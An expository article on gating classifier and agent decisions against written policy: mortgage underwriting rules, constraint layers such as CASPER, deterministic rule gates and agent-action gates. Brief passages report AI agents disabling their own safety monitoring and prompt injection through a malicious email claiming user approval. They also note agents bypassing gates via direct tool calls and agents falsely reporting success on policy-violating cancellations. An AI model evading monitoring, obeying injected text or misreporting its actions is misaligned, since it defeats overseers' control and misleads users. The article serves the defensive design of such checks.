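# Checking a classifier's decisions against policy before they take effect

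## What it means to check a decision before it takes effect

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a score for each class. Banks, payment processors and software companies connect classifiers to actions, so that the output "approve" opens a loan account and the output "fraud" stops a payment. Most of these organisations also have policies, which are stated rules about which decisions they allow, whether a person or a model proposes them. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means the learned behaviour itself.) Ordinary training improves a classifier's predictions, but a classifier that predicts well can still break a rule. A gate is any check that happens after the model's output and before the action, and that can stop or change the action.

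Mortgage lending has used such checks for years. Fannie Mae, the US company that buys home loans from lenders, runs an automated underwriting system, which *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* described in 2017. A statistical model sorts applications by their risk of delinquency, and a threshold divides them into "Approve" and "Refer with Caution". A separate set of business rules then tests whether the loan meets the company's credit policies. A loan that passes the model but fails the rules gets the result "Approve/Ineligible". Fannie Mae called the risk assessment and the rules "two gates", though strictly only the rules are a gate, because the risk threshold makes the decision that the rules check.

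### One decision, from application to payout

Take an invented lender whose classifier outputs approve, refer or decline, and whose policy has four rules:

1. The identity rule: no approval without verified identity.
2. The debt limit: no approval if debt payments exceed 40% of income.
3. The approval-gap rule: the approval rates of two groups of applicants may differ by at most 10 percentage points over a quarter.
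4. The purpose rule: no approval if the stated purpose of the loan is misleading.

An applicant earns $5,000 a month and, with the new loan, would owe $2,150 a month in debt payments, or 43% of income. The lender's software turns the form and the credit file into numbers, and the classifier uses them to compute scores of 0.81 for approve, 0.14 for refer and 0.05 for decline. The lender approves any application that scores 0.75 or more for approve, so the output is "approve", and a payment system sends the money. The approval breaks the debt limit even if the prediction behind the score is excellent.

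A gate could catch a policy-violating decision at several points. The earliest is inside the model, where a constraint layer (a final layer of a neural network) maps the scores to an output that satisfies given constraints. The next is after the model produces an output but before the rest of the system receives it. Al Shehri (2026), in *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, built a gate of this second kind for a card fraud classifier. It scores every output on mechanical checks, then releases it, blocks it, or flags it with an explanation.

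The latest point to check a decision is just before the money moves. A check there is useful even if the case passed an earlier one, because the facts may have changed since. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of an insurance claim in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*. A software agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review approves one at $4,800. Before payment, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the earlier approval is out of date. Their controller records which facts each approval rested on, cancels the permission to act when one of those facts changes, and checks again at dispatch. They concede that a plain threshold check at dispatch would have caught this case. Mortgage lenders have a similar duty. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), a lender that discovers new debts or lower income before closing must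 underwrite the loan again if the change raises the debt-to-income ratio by more than a set tolerance.

A gate can also run too late. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that a filter near the output may run after side effects have already occurred. If the lender's system emails "congratulations" as soon as the classifier outputs "approve", a gate on the payment can still stop the money from going out, but the email has already been sent.

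### The parts of a gate

Engineers who control access to computer systems named these parts long ago, and the same names apply here. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policies and computes a decision; a policy enforcement point, which enforces that decision; and a policy information point, which supplies the information that the evaluation needs. The written policy and a log bring the total to five parts. For the lender, the policy is its four rules, the decision point is a component that compares each application with them, the enforcement point is a lock on the payment system, the information point is a feed of identity results, incomes and debts, and the log is a record of every verdict.

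In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a study of gates for robots and other acting systems, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove that no request is executed without passing the gate. The proof is short because they assume that the machinery accepts commands only from the gate's output. The guarantee therefore depends on how the system is connected. If a branch manager can still release funds from an old console, the lender has no guarantee for those loans, however good its rules are. Bhadane and colleagues call this "governance bypass" and exclude it from what their controller can prevent.

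A gate can also return a wrong verdict because its facts are wrong, as when it correctly applies a debt limit to an incorrect income figure. Fannie Mae reported that in 2006–2008 mortgage lenders often understated debt-to-income ratios because they miscalculated incomes or left out second mortgages. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, a manual on access rules that depend on facts about the requester and the situation, suggests scoring each fact for freshness and accuracy and, at times, using those scores in the decision. Al Shehri acknowledges the same problem in his own gate. It accepts the classifier's reported confidence without checking it, so a compromised model that reports false confidence on an ordinary-looking input gets its wrong answer through.

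In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose that the log store the identity of the acting system, its steps so far, the proposed action, any shared state that the rules use, the resulting violation score and the intervention. They also want evaluation to be deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical results. An auditor can then rerun any evaluation from the log and check whether the verdict is the same. For the lender's applicant, the entry would hold the ratio of 43%, the version of the debt limit in force, and the verdict.

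The lender also has to choose what happens when the gate is down. A fail-open gate lets decisions pass unchecked, and a fail-closed gate stops them all. In Al Shehri's simulation on about 57,000 card transactions, a gate that was unavailable 1% of the time released 575 unchecked outputs when it failed open and denied 574 correct ones when it failed closed. Failing closed is easier to justify for a loan, which can usually wait an hour, than for a card payment at a till, which cannot.

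### What a gate can return

Four verdicts cover the possibilities. The table sets them beside the terms of two of the proposals above.

| Verdict | What happens to an approved loan | Qin and colleagues | Closest terms in Bhadane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The lender pays out | allow | allow, monitor |
| Block | The approval does not take effect | deny | deny |
| Replace | Another decision takes its place, such as a smaller loan | modify | none |
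| Refer | A person or another process takes over the case | escalate | escalate, require evidence, pause |

Bhadane and colleagues have a seventh term, "rollback", for undoing an effect that has already occurred. Rollback is a form of repair, which a gate does not do.

The outcome of a decision depends on more than whether the check allows or blocks it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enterprise AI systems, counts an allowed action as executed only if every duty attached to it also succeeds, and as failed if a mandatory duty cannot be completed. The lender might attach a duty to send the borrower a cost disclosure before paying out. A blocked approval also needs a follow-up, because the applicant has not been declined and is still waiting for an answer. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) gives lenders steps for this situation: check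 the data, correct or update it, resubmit the loan, and, if the result stands, consider underwriting it by hand.

Referral is the verdict that designers most easily overuse. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a gate can call for human approval but can't be replaced by it, since somebody must still decide when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what the approval allows. They also doubt that a reviewer with a lot to read and little time will do more than rubber-stamp the decision. The usual measure is coverage, the share of cases decided automatically. A gate that refers every application has no missed violations (decisions that break the policy and get through) and no false blocks (acceptable decisions that the gate stops or changes). But its coverage is zero, so the lender gains nothing from using the classifier.

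### Why the four rules differ in kind

Software can check the identity rule by looking for a successful verification in the file, regardless of the classifier's score. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for deciding which requirements suit a check at the moment of action. Good candidates concern something a machine can observe beforehand, can be stated as a precise rule, need little social or ethical judgement, and guard against harm that is hard to undo. In his example, a purchasing agent may send orders only to approved vendors and needs human approval above €5,000, and both requirements rate high. The identity rule is the same type of requirement, but the gate reads only the recorded result, so a forged passport that fooled the identity check would also get past the gate.

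The debt limit is just as easy to compute, but it may overrule an accurate prediction. Until July 2017, Fannie Mae's rules rejected loans with a debt-to-income ratio between 45% and 50% unless the borrower had twelve months of payments in reserve and a loan of at most 80% of the home's value. Fannie Mae described two illustrative borrowers with ratios of 48%. The first had a credit score of 740, a 20% down payment and six months of reserves, and the updated model rated this loan about as risky as an average recent purchase. The second had a score of 660, a 10% down payment and no reserves. The older model approved both loans, but the rule rejected them. Judged by the updated model, the rule was right to reject the second loan but wrong to reject the first. About 3–4% of recent applications had passed the model but failed this rule.

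Fannie Mae laid a crude limit over a better-informed model in 2009. Its stated reason was that any model is only as accurate as its data and assumptions, and both were then in doubt. By 2017 it trusted the data enough to leave the 45–50% range to the model, but it kept the ceiling at 50%, which still stood in its 2025 guide. For the invented lender, this means that blocking the applicant at 43% is a correct verdict, not a false block, even if she would have repaid in full. The loan is lost because of the rule, so a more accurate gate would not recover it.

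The approval-gap rule applies to many decisions together, so no single approval can break it. Suppose that in one quarter the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group (60%) and 245 of 500 from the other (49%). The gap is 11 points, one more than the rule allows. Five more approvals in the second group would have reduced it to exactly 10, but the rule doesn't specify which five of the 255 unsuccessful applicants the lender should have approved. A gap of 14 points in the second week doesn't show that the lender will break the rule either, since the gap may shrink by the end of the quarter. A gate that sees one application at a time therefore can't check the rule. A gate that keeps a running count might do better. One attempt at this is a shield, a separate decision-maker that changes as few decisions as it can to keep a property true.

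Applying the purpose rule requires judgement. According to Bhadane and colleagues, their controller can establish whether the required evidence is present, where it came from, and whether it agrees with the recorded facts. It can't establish whether an assessment is right in substance, and such cases go to a person. A gate can therefore detect that an applicant who wants money for a new roof is renting a flat, but not that a homeowner who writes "new roof" means to pay off gambling debts. Two honest loan officers might disagree about an applicant who plans to spend some of the money on each. Fannie Mae is similarly cautious about suspicious data. According to its *Selling Guide*, its system shows lenders "red flag" messages about possible data manipulation, but the messages don't change the underwriting recommendation, and their absence doesn't mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data.

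### Training, testing, gating and auditing

The lender has other ways to pursue the same four rules. It could train the classifier to comply, for instance by penalising approvals above the debt limit during training. Violations would become rarer, with no assurance about the next one. Kaptein and colleagues make this point about written instructions to a language model, which shift the probabilities of its actions and enforce nothing, and it applies equally to a penalty in training. (A constraint layer is different, because there the structure of the output rules the violation out, whatever the model has learned.)

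Testing a classifier before release estimates how often its decisions violate policy. If 20 of 10,000 test applications end in an approval above the limit, the lender can expect about 100 such approvals among the next 50,000 applications, provided that the new applicants resemble those in the test, but it can't tell which applications they will be. A gate checks each decision before it takes effect, so the result of the check can still change the outcome.

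A post hoc audit reviews recorded decisions after they have taken effect. It can find violations and lead to compensation, discipline or a better model, but by then the loan has been paid out. Qin and colleagues take two terms from earlier research on rule-governed software: regimentation, for blocking a forbidden action in advance, and sanctioning, for penalising it afterwards. Some organisations can only act afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues note that a company renting an outside service may receive its logs but have no way to intercept its actions. An audit has one advantage over any gate, because it lets reviewers examine a whole quarter's decisions together. If the lender pays out three days after approval, an "audit team" that reviews files on the second day and can stop payment is a gate, despite its name.

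Researchers and practitioners disagree about where the check belongs. Some build the constraint into the classifier's output layer so that the model cannot produce a forbidden output. Others keep fixed rules outside the model, in a policy engine that a compliance officer can read and change without retraining anything. Others use a second model, since rules like the purpose rule require interpreting text and context. Advocates of auditing would let most decisions take effect and focus on reviewing the record, which shows patterns across many cases. These groups disagree about which policies can be enforced one decision at a time, how much the check reduces accuracy, and what it prevents that an audit would not.

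## The case for building the constraint into the classifier's output

Researchers who put the rule inside the model argue that if a network cannot produce a forbidden output, its outputs need no correction afterwards. The lender's classifier, for example, would never return "approve" for an applicant with unverified identity. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, compare this with the usual ways of certifying a network. Formal verification, which proves properties of a finished network, scales badly, and testing can't guarantee that the next output will comply. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, expect that writing down requirements will become a standard step in building models, as it already is for other software. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting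 Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add that a collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft can't halt with an error message in mid-air, so it has to correct a bad output and carry on.

Some proponents also expect the network to learn better when it trains with the rule in place. It doesn't have to learn the rule from examples, so it may predict more accurately from less data. This claim needs separate evidence, because a layer can guarantee valid outputs without improving what the network has learned.

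### The first constraint layers

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz began with rules in which one label implies another. For example, a medical image labelled "stomach" must also be labelled "gastrointestinal system". Their layer leaves the stomach score unchanged and, if the gastrointestinal score is lower, raises it to match. "Stomach" then never appears without the broader label, whatever threshold turns scores into labels. Their more general model, the coherent-by-construction network CCN(h), where h is the underlying network, also handles rules with several conditions and with negation. For example, an image that shows the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show its lower part. The model gives the conclusion a score at least as high as the lowest score among the conditions. If a condition requires a class to be absent, the score for that condition is 1 − v, where v is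 the class's score. The method excludes rule sets in which a class depends, through a chain of rules, on its own absence.

They also changed the training. For example, the network might score "stomach" 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" 0.1 for an image that shows the gastrointestinal system but no stomach. The layer then outputs 0.3 for both. An ordinary training loss computed on those outputs pushes the stomach score up, because that also raises the output for the correct broader label. Their constraint loss counts the stomach score toward the broader label only when the image shows a stomach, so training lowers the stomach score and raises the gastrointestinal system score directly. Their models outperformed earlier methods on 20 hierarchical benchmarks and on 16 with more general rules.

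Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, worked with probabilities of complete outputs:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's probability for output y given input x, c is 1 if the output satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the lender's network assigns 0.5 to approve, 0.3 to refer and 0.2 to decline, and the rules forbid approval, the layer returns 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

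Three outputs are easy to list, but a map has far too many possible routes. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compile the rules into a circuit, a graph of sums and products that computes Z without visiting every output. They tested it on maps from the game Warcraft II, where the network receives an image of the terrain and must predict the minimum-weight path between opposite corners of a 12×12 grid. An ordinary image network, ResNet-18, matched the correct path on 55.0% of maps and produced a valid path on 56.9%. With the semantic probabilistic layer, the figures were 78.2% and 100%. However, the compiled rules had a size of 10 billion, which may help explain why later researchers looked for lighter methods.

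### Self-correcting networks and the accuracy theorem

Leino and colleagues write rules about the order of the class scores because some systems use the whole ranking, not just the top class. Each rule, called a safe-ordering constraint, pairs a condition on the input with a requirement on that order. Under one of their aircraft rules, the advisory "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The lender's identity rule can be written in the same form, so that if identity is unverified, "approve" must score below "refer" or below "decline".

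The self-correcting layer first checks whether the network's output already complies. If it doesn't, the layer works in four steps:

1. It collects the requirements whose conditions the input meets.
2. It splits them into alternatives, each a list of pairs of the form "this class below that one", and puts first the alternatives that let the network's top class stay on top.
3. It draws each alternative as a graph, with an arrow from the higher class to the lower. A loop means that the alternative contradicts itself, so the layer takes the first one without a loop.
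4. It reassigns the existing scores to the classes in an order that fits the graph.

In the paper's example, the five advisories have scores of 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the first, "clear of conflict", wrongly has the lowest. The layer changes the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, so "clear of conflict" ranks third and the second advisory still ranks first. If the rules contradict each other for some input, no order can satisfy them all, so the layer abstains. For the lender, that would mean a referral.

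The layer keeps the network's top class whenever at least one permitted order has that class on top. The accuracy theorem follows from this. If the rules permit the correct class to be on top for every input, then the layer keeps the original network's top class whenever it is correct, so the corrected network is right on those inputs too. This holds for any distribution of inputs.

Much depends on what "correct" means in that condition. If the lender counts an approval as correct whenever the borrower would have repaid, some applicants with unverified identity are correct approvals, the condition fails, and the layer will turn right answers into wrong ones. If "correct" means the decision that a careful officer would make under the policy, the condition holds by definition. Leino and colleagues are explicit that their layer puts safety first when the two conflict. (How much accuracy a rule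 costs in general is a separate calculation.)

Of the 45 aircraft networks used to test the layer, 36 originally violated at least one safety property. With the layer, all 45 complied and accuracy stayed at 100%. ART, a method that trains networks towards compliance, also made all 45 safe, but accuracy fell to about 94%. The 100% is limited evidence that the layer preserves accuracy, because the test labels came from the original networks and no test case required a different top class. A harder test used an image dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups, and required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group. The original network violated this requirement on about 98% of inputs. The layer removed every violation without loss of accuracy, and added less than a millisecond per image.

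Leino and colleagues found no clear advantage in training the network with the layer attached over adding the layer after training.

### CASPER's projection

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer meant to keep the guarantee on much larger problems. The layer projects the scores onto the nearest point, by Euclidean distance, at which they still add up to 1 and a permitted class has the highest score by a small margin.

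Suppose the lender's identity rule applies to an applicant with no verified identity, whose scores are approve 0.5, refer 0.3 and decline 0.2. In this example, the lender acts on the highest-scoring class instead of using a threshold, and the margin is 0.01. CASPER tries each permitted class as the highest-scoring one.

- To make "refer" win, the layer pools its score with every score that is higher or within the margin, here only "approve". The new score for "refer" is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405, "approve" gets 0.01 less, and "decline" keeps 0.2. The squared distance from the original scores is about 0.022.
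- To make "decline" win, the layer has to pool all three. "Decline" gets (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.34 and the others get 0.33. The squared distance is about 0.049.

"Refer" needs the smaller change, so the layer returns approve 0.395, refer 0.405 and decline 0.2.

In the "decline" calculation, an exact projection would have left "refer" at 0.3 and returned 0.345, 0.3 and 0.355. CASPER's formula takes a shortcut that changes "refer" unnecessarily but avoids a slow sorting step on a graphics processor. Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut never changes which class wins.

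They also prove that the winner is always the permitted class with the highest original score. Crossing out "approve" and taking the highest-scoring class that remains would also give "refer", and the semantic probabilistic layer makes the same choice. The 0.405 is only the smallest change that puts "refer" on top, so it is not a better estimate of anything. For one rule about one output, the projection adds nothing to the decision. Any benefit has to come from using it in training or with rules that link several outputs.

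### Rules that link several outputs

Suppose the lender's network also predicts a loan amount, which can be none, small or large. Under the policy, an approval needs an amount, and an applicant with unverified identity gets no amount. CASPER's rules are about output variables, but the lender can include the identity result as the first variable, with a score of 1 on its recorded value, followed by the decision and then the amount.

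A layer that simply worked through the variables in this order could get stuck. Neither rule mentions both identity and decision, so it might settle on "approve" and then find that one rule demands an amount and the other forbids it. CASPER avoids this by compiling the rules before any applicant arrives. It writes each rule as a signed clause, which is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

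- the decision is refer or decline, or the amount is small or large;
- the identity is verified, or the amount is none.

Compilation starts from the last variable, the amount. "Small or large" and "none" have no value in common, so the amount can't satisfy both clauses, and one of the other alternatives must hold. This gives a new clause: the identity is verified, or the decision is refer or decline. Logicians call this step signed resolution, and here it derives the original identity rule from two rules about amounts. CASPER repeats the step for each earlier variable, back to the first.

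At run time the layer works forwards through the variables. Identity is unverified, so the decision must be "refer" or "decline", and the projection picks "refer". The amount must then be "none". Konathala and colleagues prove that, after compilation, every choice leaves at least one permitted value for the next variable, provided the rules can be satisfied at all. Identity has to come first because, if it came last, the layer could satisfy the rules by changing the record to "verified".

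The order also affects the quality of the output, because the layer fixes each variable without looking ahead. For example, the network might score a verified applicant's decision at 0.51 for approve and 0.49 for refer, and the amount at 0.96 for none, 0.03 for small and 0.01 for large. If the decision comes first, CASPER keeps "approve" and then has to award a small loan, despite its score of 0.03. If the amount comes first, CASPER returns "none" and "refer", which is also valid and fits the scores far better.

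Compilation can also take a very long time. The bound on its running time is proportional to (r + n) · k^(w+1), where r is the number of clauses, n the number of variables, k the largest number of values that any variable can take, and w the conflict width. The width is the largest number of earlier variables that the rules link to any one variable, including links that resolution creates. With ten values per variable and a width of six, k^(w+1) is ten million. A good variable order can keep the width small, but for some rule sets every order gives a large width.

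### Training with the layer in place

The projection makes training harder. Had the network scored the applicant at approve 0.45 and refer 0.35, the layer would have returned the same 0.395 and 0.405. The training signal that passes back through the layer therefore carries no information about the gap between the two scores, and the network doesn't learn that "approve" was too high. Konathala and colleagues add a penalty on the squared distance between the original and corrected scores. For this applicant, the penalty lowers "approve" and raises "refer", so the layer should have less to correct over time.

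Their Warcraft experiment separates the effect of training from that of the layer itself. The rules require a connected route from corner to corner, and each position depends only on the one before it. Every method used the same ResNet-18 network, and the authors stopped any method that needed more than 5 seconds per training example.

| Method | 12×12: cheapest path | 12×12: valid path | 30×30: cheapest path | 30×30: valid path |
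|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| CTSketch (approximates the rules in training) | 60.4% | 62.8% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| CCN+ | 74.2% | 100% | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER in training, then removed | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| CASPER added after training | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
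| CASPER in training and in use | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

CCN+, a 2024 successor to CCN(h), gives every possible value of a variable its own yes-or-no output, which makes large problems hard to handle. On the smaller grid, one pass through the training data took 203 seconds with CCN+, 12 with CASPER and 2 with CTSketch. On the larger grid, it took 81 seconds with CASPER and 18 with CTSketch.

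Almost all of the improvement comes from using the layer. Training with it added 0.4 points on the small grid and 0.6 on the large one. Training with the layer but without the distance penalty gave slightly worse results than training without the layer.

The semantic probabilistic layer's timeout also needs careful interpretation. Ahmed and colleagues ran the layer on 12×12 maps, with a different encoding of the rules, and it matched the reference path exactly on 78.2% of them. On that stricter measure, CASPER scored 73.9%. The set-ups differ too much to rank the two methods, but the older one is still useful at this size, so the main advance is the 30×30 result.

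### Digit sums and Sudoku

In the digit experiment, the network reads a row of handwritten digits and also predicts their total, and the rule requires the digits it reads to add up to that total. With 2 digits, CASPER got the total right 95.9% of the time, slightly below the exact methods, which reached about 97%. By 16 digits, the exact methods had all timed out, while CASPER scored 84.5% and CTSketch 82.4%. At 256 digits they scored 11.8% and 8.4%, and at 1,024 their scores were almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.3%. Their running times were also nearly equal, at about 240 seconds per pass for 1,024 digits. A version of CASPER that solved the projection exactly took 815 seconds at 256 digits, compared with 62 for the shortcut, and timed out at 1,024.

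The CASPER layer's large gain over an unconstrained network came mostly from correcting totals to match digits the network had already read correctly. With 16 digits, the unconstrained network read 98.8% of the digits correctly but predicted the right total only 4.3% of the time. Adding CASPER after training raised accuracy on the total to 84.0% and left accuracy on the digits almost unchanged. Ordinary addition can make the same correction, and several rival methods, including CTSketch, simply added up the predicted digits. Training with CASPER in place raised accuracy on the total to 85.8% at 16 digits and from 7.8% to 10.3% at 256, but lowered it from 49.0% to 47.4% at 64. It also reduced the average size of the layer's corrections at every length.

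CASPER was less accurate than a more specialised method on the related task of adding two long numbers. With 100-digit numbers, CASPER was right 13.8% of the time, against 28.0% for DeepSoftLog, which has a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits. At 256 digits, DeepSoftLog timed out and CASPER was only marginally more accurate than CTSketch, which scored 0%.

The Sudoku test used 10,000 boards with handwritten clues. One network reads the clues, a second fills the board, and CASPER then enforces the ban on duplicates in rows, columns and boxes. This produced correct solutions for 66.0% of boards, against 25.2% with CTSketch. The gap narrowed to 84.7% against 81.0% after a third network blanked out doubtful cells and a conventional solver refilled them. A conventional solver applied later can therefore recover much of the benefit of a layer inside the model.

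### An outside test

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, tested several of these ideas on artificial problems where they could vary the rules. They compared CCN+, but not CASPER, with two alternatives. In the first, an ordinary network makes its prediction, and an exact solver then finds the valid output that changes the fewest labels. The second is a sequential network that predicts each label using the earlier ones and is not given the rules.

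On the hardest rule sets, accuracy was higher than a plain network's by about 1 point with CCN+, 3.9 points with the solver and 7.5 points with the sequential network. With more restrictive rules, CCN+ was 1.6 points worse than the plain network, while the solver was still 1.6 points better. More training data reduced the benefit of the rules. With 16,000 examples, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and the solver's gain fell to 1.7 points.

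In the hardest setting, 1.1% of the sequential network's outputs still broke the rules, compared with 10.5% of the plain network's. That is too many if the lender can't tolerate any violations, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair. Their results undermine the claim about learning far more than the claim about guarantees. On these problems, a strong predictor with a separate correction step looks like a better choice than a network trained around CCN+.

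### What the layer cannot guarantee

A constraint layer can only enforce rules about the network's outputs and about facts that it receives. It can enforce the lender's debt limit if other software first works out that 43% is over the limit and passes that result to the layer. CASPER can't handle a loan amount in exact dollars, because it accepts only variables with a finite list of values. None of these layers can enforce the approval-gap rule, because the lender would run them on one applicant at a time. Buleshnyi and colleagues name fairness as a case that needs constraints across several inputs, which their own test problems don't support. For the purpose rule, the lender could train the network to output "misleading purpose" and have the layer forbid approval when it does, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as that prediction.

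Valid outputs can also be wrong. CASPER produced a valid path on every 30×30 map but found the optimal path on only about one in eight. In the digit task, the predicted digits always added up to the predicted total, but with 256 digits that total was wrong nearly nine times out of ten. A lender whose network never approves an unverified applicant may still refuse most of the people it should accept.

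The statement that no later correction is necessary is also too strong, because a layer can't correct for facts that change before payment, as they did with the insurance claim.

### When the policy changes

Supporters of this approach disagree about whether a lender that changes its rules has to retrain the network. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz write that their layer and network are so tightly integrated that changing the layer makes no sense without changing how the network trains. For example, in one of their small experiments, two classes together made up a third, broader class, and the network did not learn the broader class at all because the layer could compute it from the other two. If someone later deleted the rule relating the three classes, the network would have no useful score for the broader class.

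Konathala and colleagues reply that their layer can be added to an existing network without retraining. Leino and colleagues say the same of theirs, since its guarantee holds whatever the network has learned. The lender would write the new rules and recompile them without changing the network. Lowering the debt limit from 40% to 36% wouldn't require new rules or recompiling, because only the software that computes the "over the limit" fact would change. A new kind of decision, such as "approve with a co-signer", would still require training, because the network has no score for it.

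The Warcraft results support this reply, since a layer added after training did almost as well as one present throughout. But they also weaken the argument for putting the rule in the model. If the network gains so little from training with the rule, the lender could keep the rule in separate software that picks the best permitted class. The lender would lose only the layer's ability to decide several linked outputs together.

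## The case for fixed rules outside the model

Some designers would move the rule out of the network and into ordinary software between the model and the action. They want this software to be a deterministic gate, which always gives the same verdict on the same input. Kaptein and colleagues want auditors to be able to rerun verdicts from the log, and they argue that enforcement doesn't work without a deterministic gate. If the lender's gate blocked an applicant on one run and let her through on the next, an auditor couldn't tell whether someone had falsified the log or the gate had varied. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that logs would then be unverifiable and nobody could state a compliance guarantee.

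Constraint layers are deterministic too, so the argument from determinism supports them as well as fixed rules. A deterministic rule can also be wrong, in which case it is wrong in the same way every time. In a small test, Ravindran and Deochake (2026, *ToolGuardian*) gave a set of logic rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model the same structured facts about 20 actions proposed by software agents. All three judged all 20 correctly. Twenty cases are too few to establish an error rate, but on this evidence the advantage of rules is that people can predict and reproduce the verdicts, not that the verdicts are more accurate.

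People can also read the rules. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for gates on software agents, developed at the company where Uchibeke works. One of its rules denies any refund above the per-transaction limit. A compliance officer can compare that rule with the written policy, and changing the limit means editing one number. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, so that the officer only has to choose a type of rule and fill in its thresholds. They also advise running each new rule in a flag-only mode first, which logs verdicts without enforcing them, because rules that are sensible on their own can together block most useful work.

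The third advantage is that the model can't alter the rules. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A separate gate is safe only if the agent can't change or bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write and run code might bypass it by calling a tool directly. The lender's classifier is much easier to contain because it outputs one of three labels and can't edit files.

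### How the gate reaches a verdict

A deterministic gate works in four steps. It intercepts the proposed action, reads the current state from the organisation's records, and evaluates its predicates in a fixed order. (A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of the data.) It then either lets the action execute or returns a reason, in which case nothing changes. The lender's first two rules become:

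```
if decision = approve:
    require identity_status = verified
        otherwise block: "identity not verified"
    require monthly_debt ≤ 0.40 × monthly_income
        otherwise block: "debt payments above 40% of income"
allow
```

The applicant at 43% fails the second predicate, so the gate blocks her approval and returns the second reason, regardless of the classifier's score of 0.81.

Both predicates state what an approval requires, rather than what forbids one. With complete records, either form would give the same verdicts. But if the file has no income figure, a rule that forbids approval when the ratio is above 40% would let the approval through, because nothing shows that the ratio is too high. A requirement blocks the approval until the figure is there. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into gates, and it is designed to prefer requirements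 for confirmations and authorisations for this reason. The gate also takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If an agent reads "the user has approved this transfer" in a malicious email and repeats it, the gate doesn't count it as an approval.

In the Open Agent Passport, each agent has a signed credential that lists its permitted actions and limits. The gate first confirms that the credential is active and covers the action, that a set of rules exists for that action, and that the agent's level of identity verification is high enough. It then evaluates the rules one by one, and the first failure decides the verdict. Over 1,000 decisions, the median delay was 53 milliseconds. In a contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers succeeded in manipulating the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, none of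 879 attempts succeeded. A strict enough policy would produce that result against any attacker, so the result is evidence that the gate was hard to bypass but not that its rules were well chosen.

Other rules depend on where a fact came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate for such rules, first circulated as PCAS and since renamed FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links each event to the later events that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a database language that can apply a definition repeatedly. The lender could use it for unverified documents:

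- An uploaded payslip is unverified until someone checks it.
- Anything that depends on an unverified item is itself unverified.
- No approval may be unverified.

If the income figure comes from the payslip, the debt ratio from the income, and the approval from the ratio, applying the second rule three times marks the approval as unverified, and the gate blocks it. A gate that checked only the ratio would have no grounds for blocking it. Datalog suits this job because evaluating its rules on a finite set of facts always ends and always gives the same answer. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied.

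### Four gates for an airline agent

The most detailed evidence on hand-written gates comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which uses the airline part of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, a language model acts as a customer-service agent for simulated customers. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, but its tools don't enforce it. An agent can cancel a reservation against policy, receive no error message, and report success. In 78% of failures with gpt-4o-mini, the smaller of the paper's two main models, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

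They wrote four gates:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments make the booking eligible.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

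In five attempts at each of 50 tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded on 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without the gates and 105 (42.0%) with them. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to sampling luck. It could still be specific to these 50 tasks, because both experiments used them and there was no held-out set. The model also became more consistent with the gates, and the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

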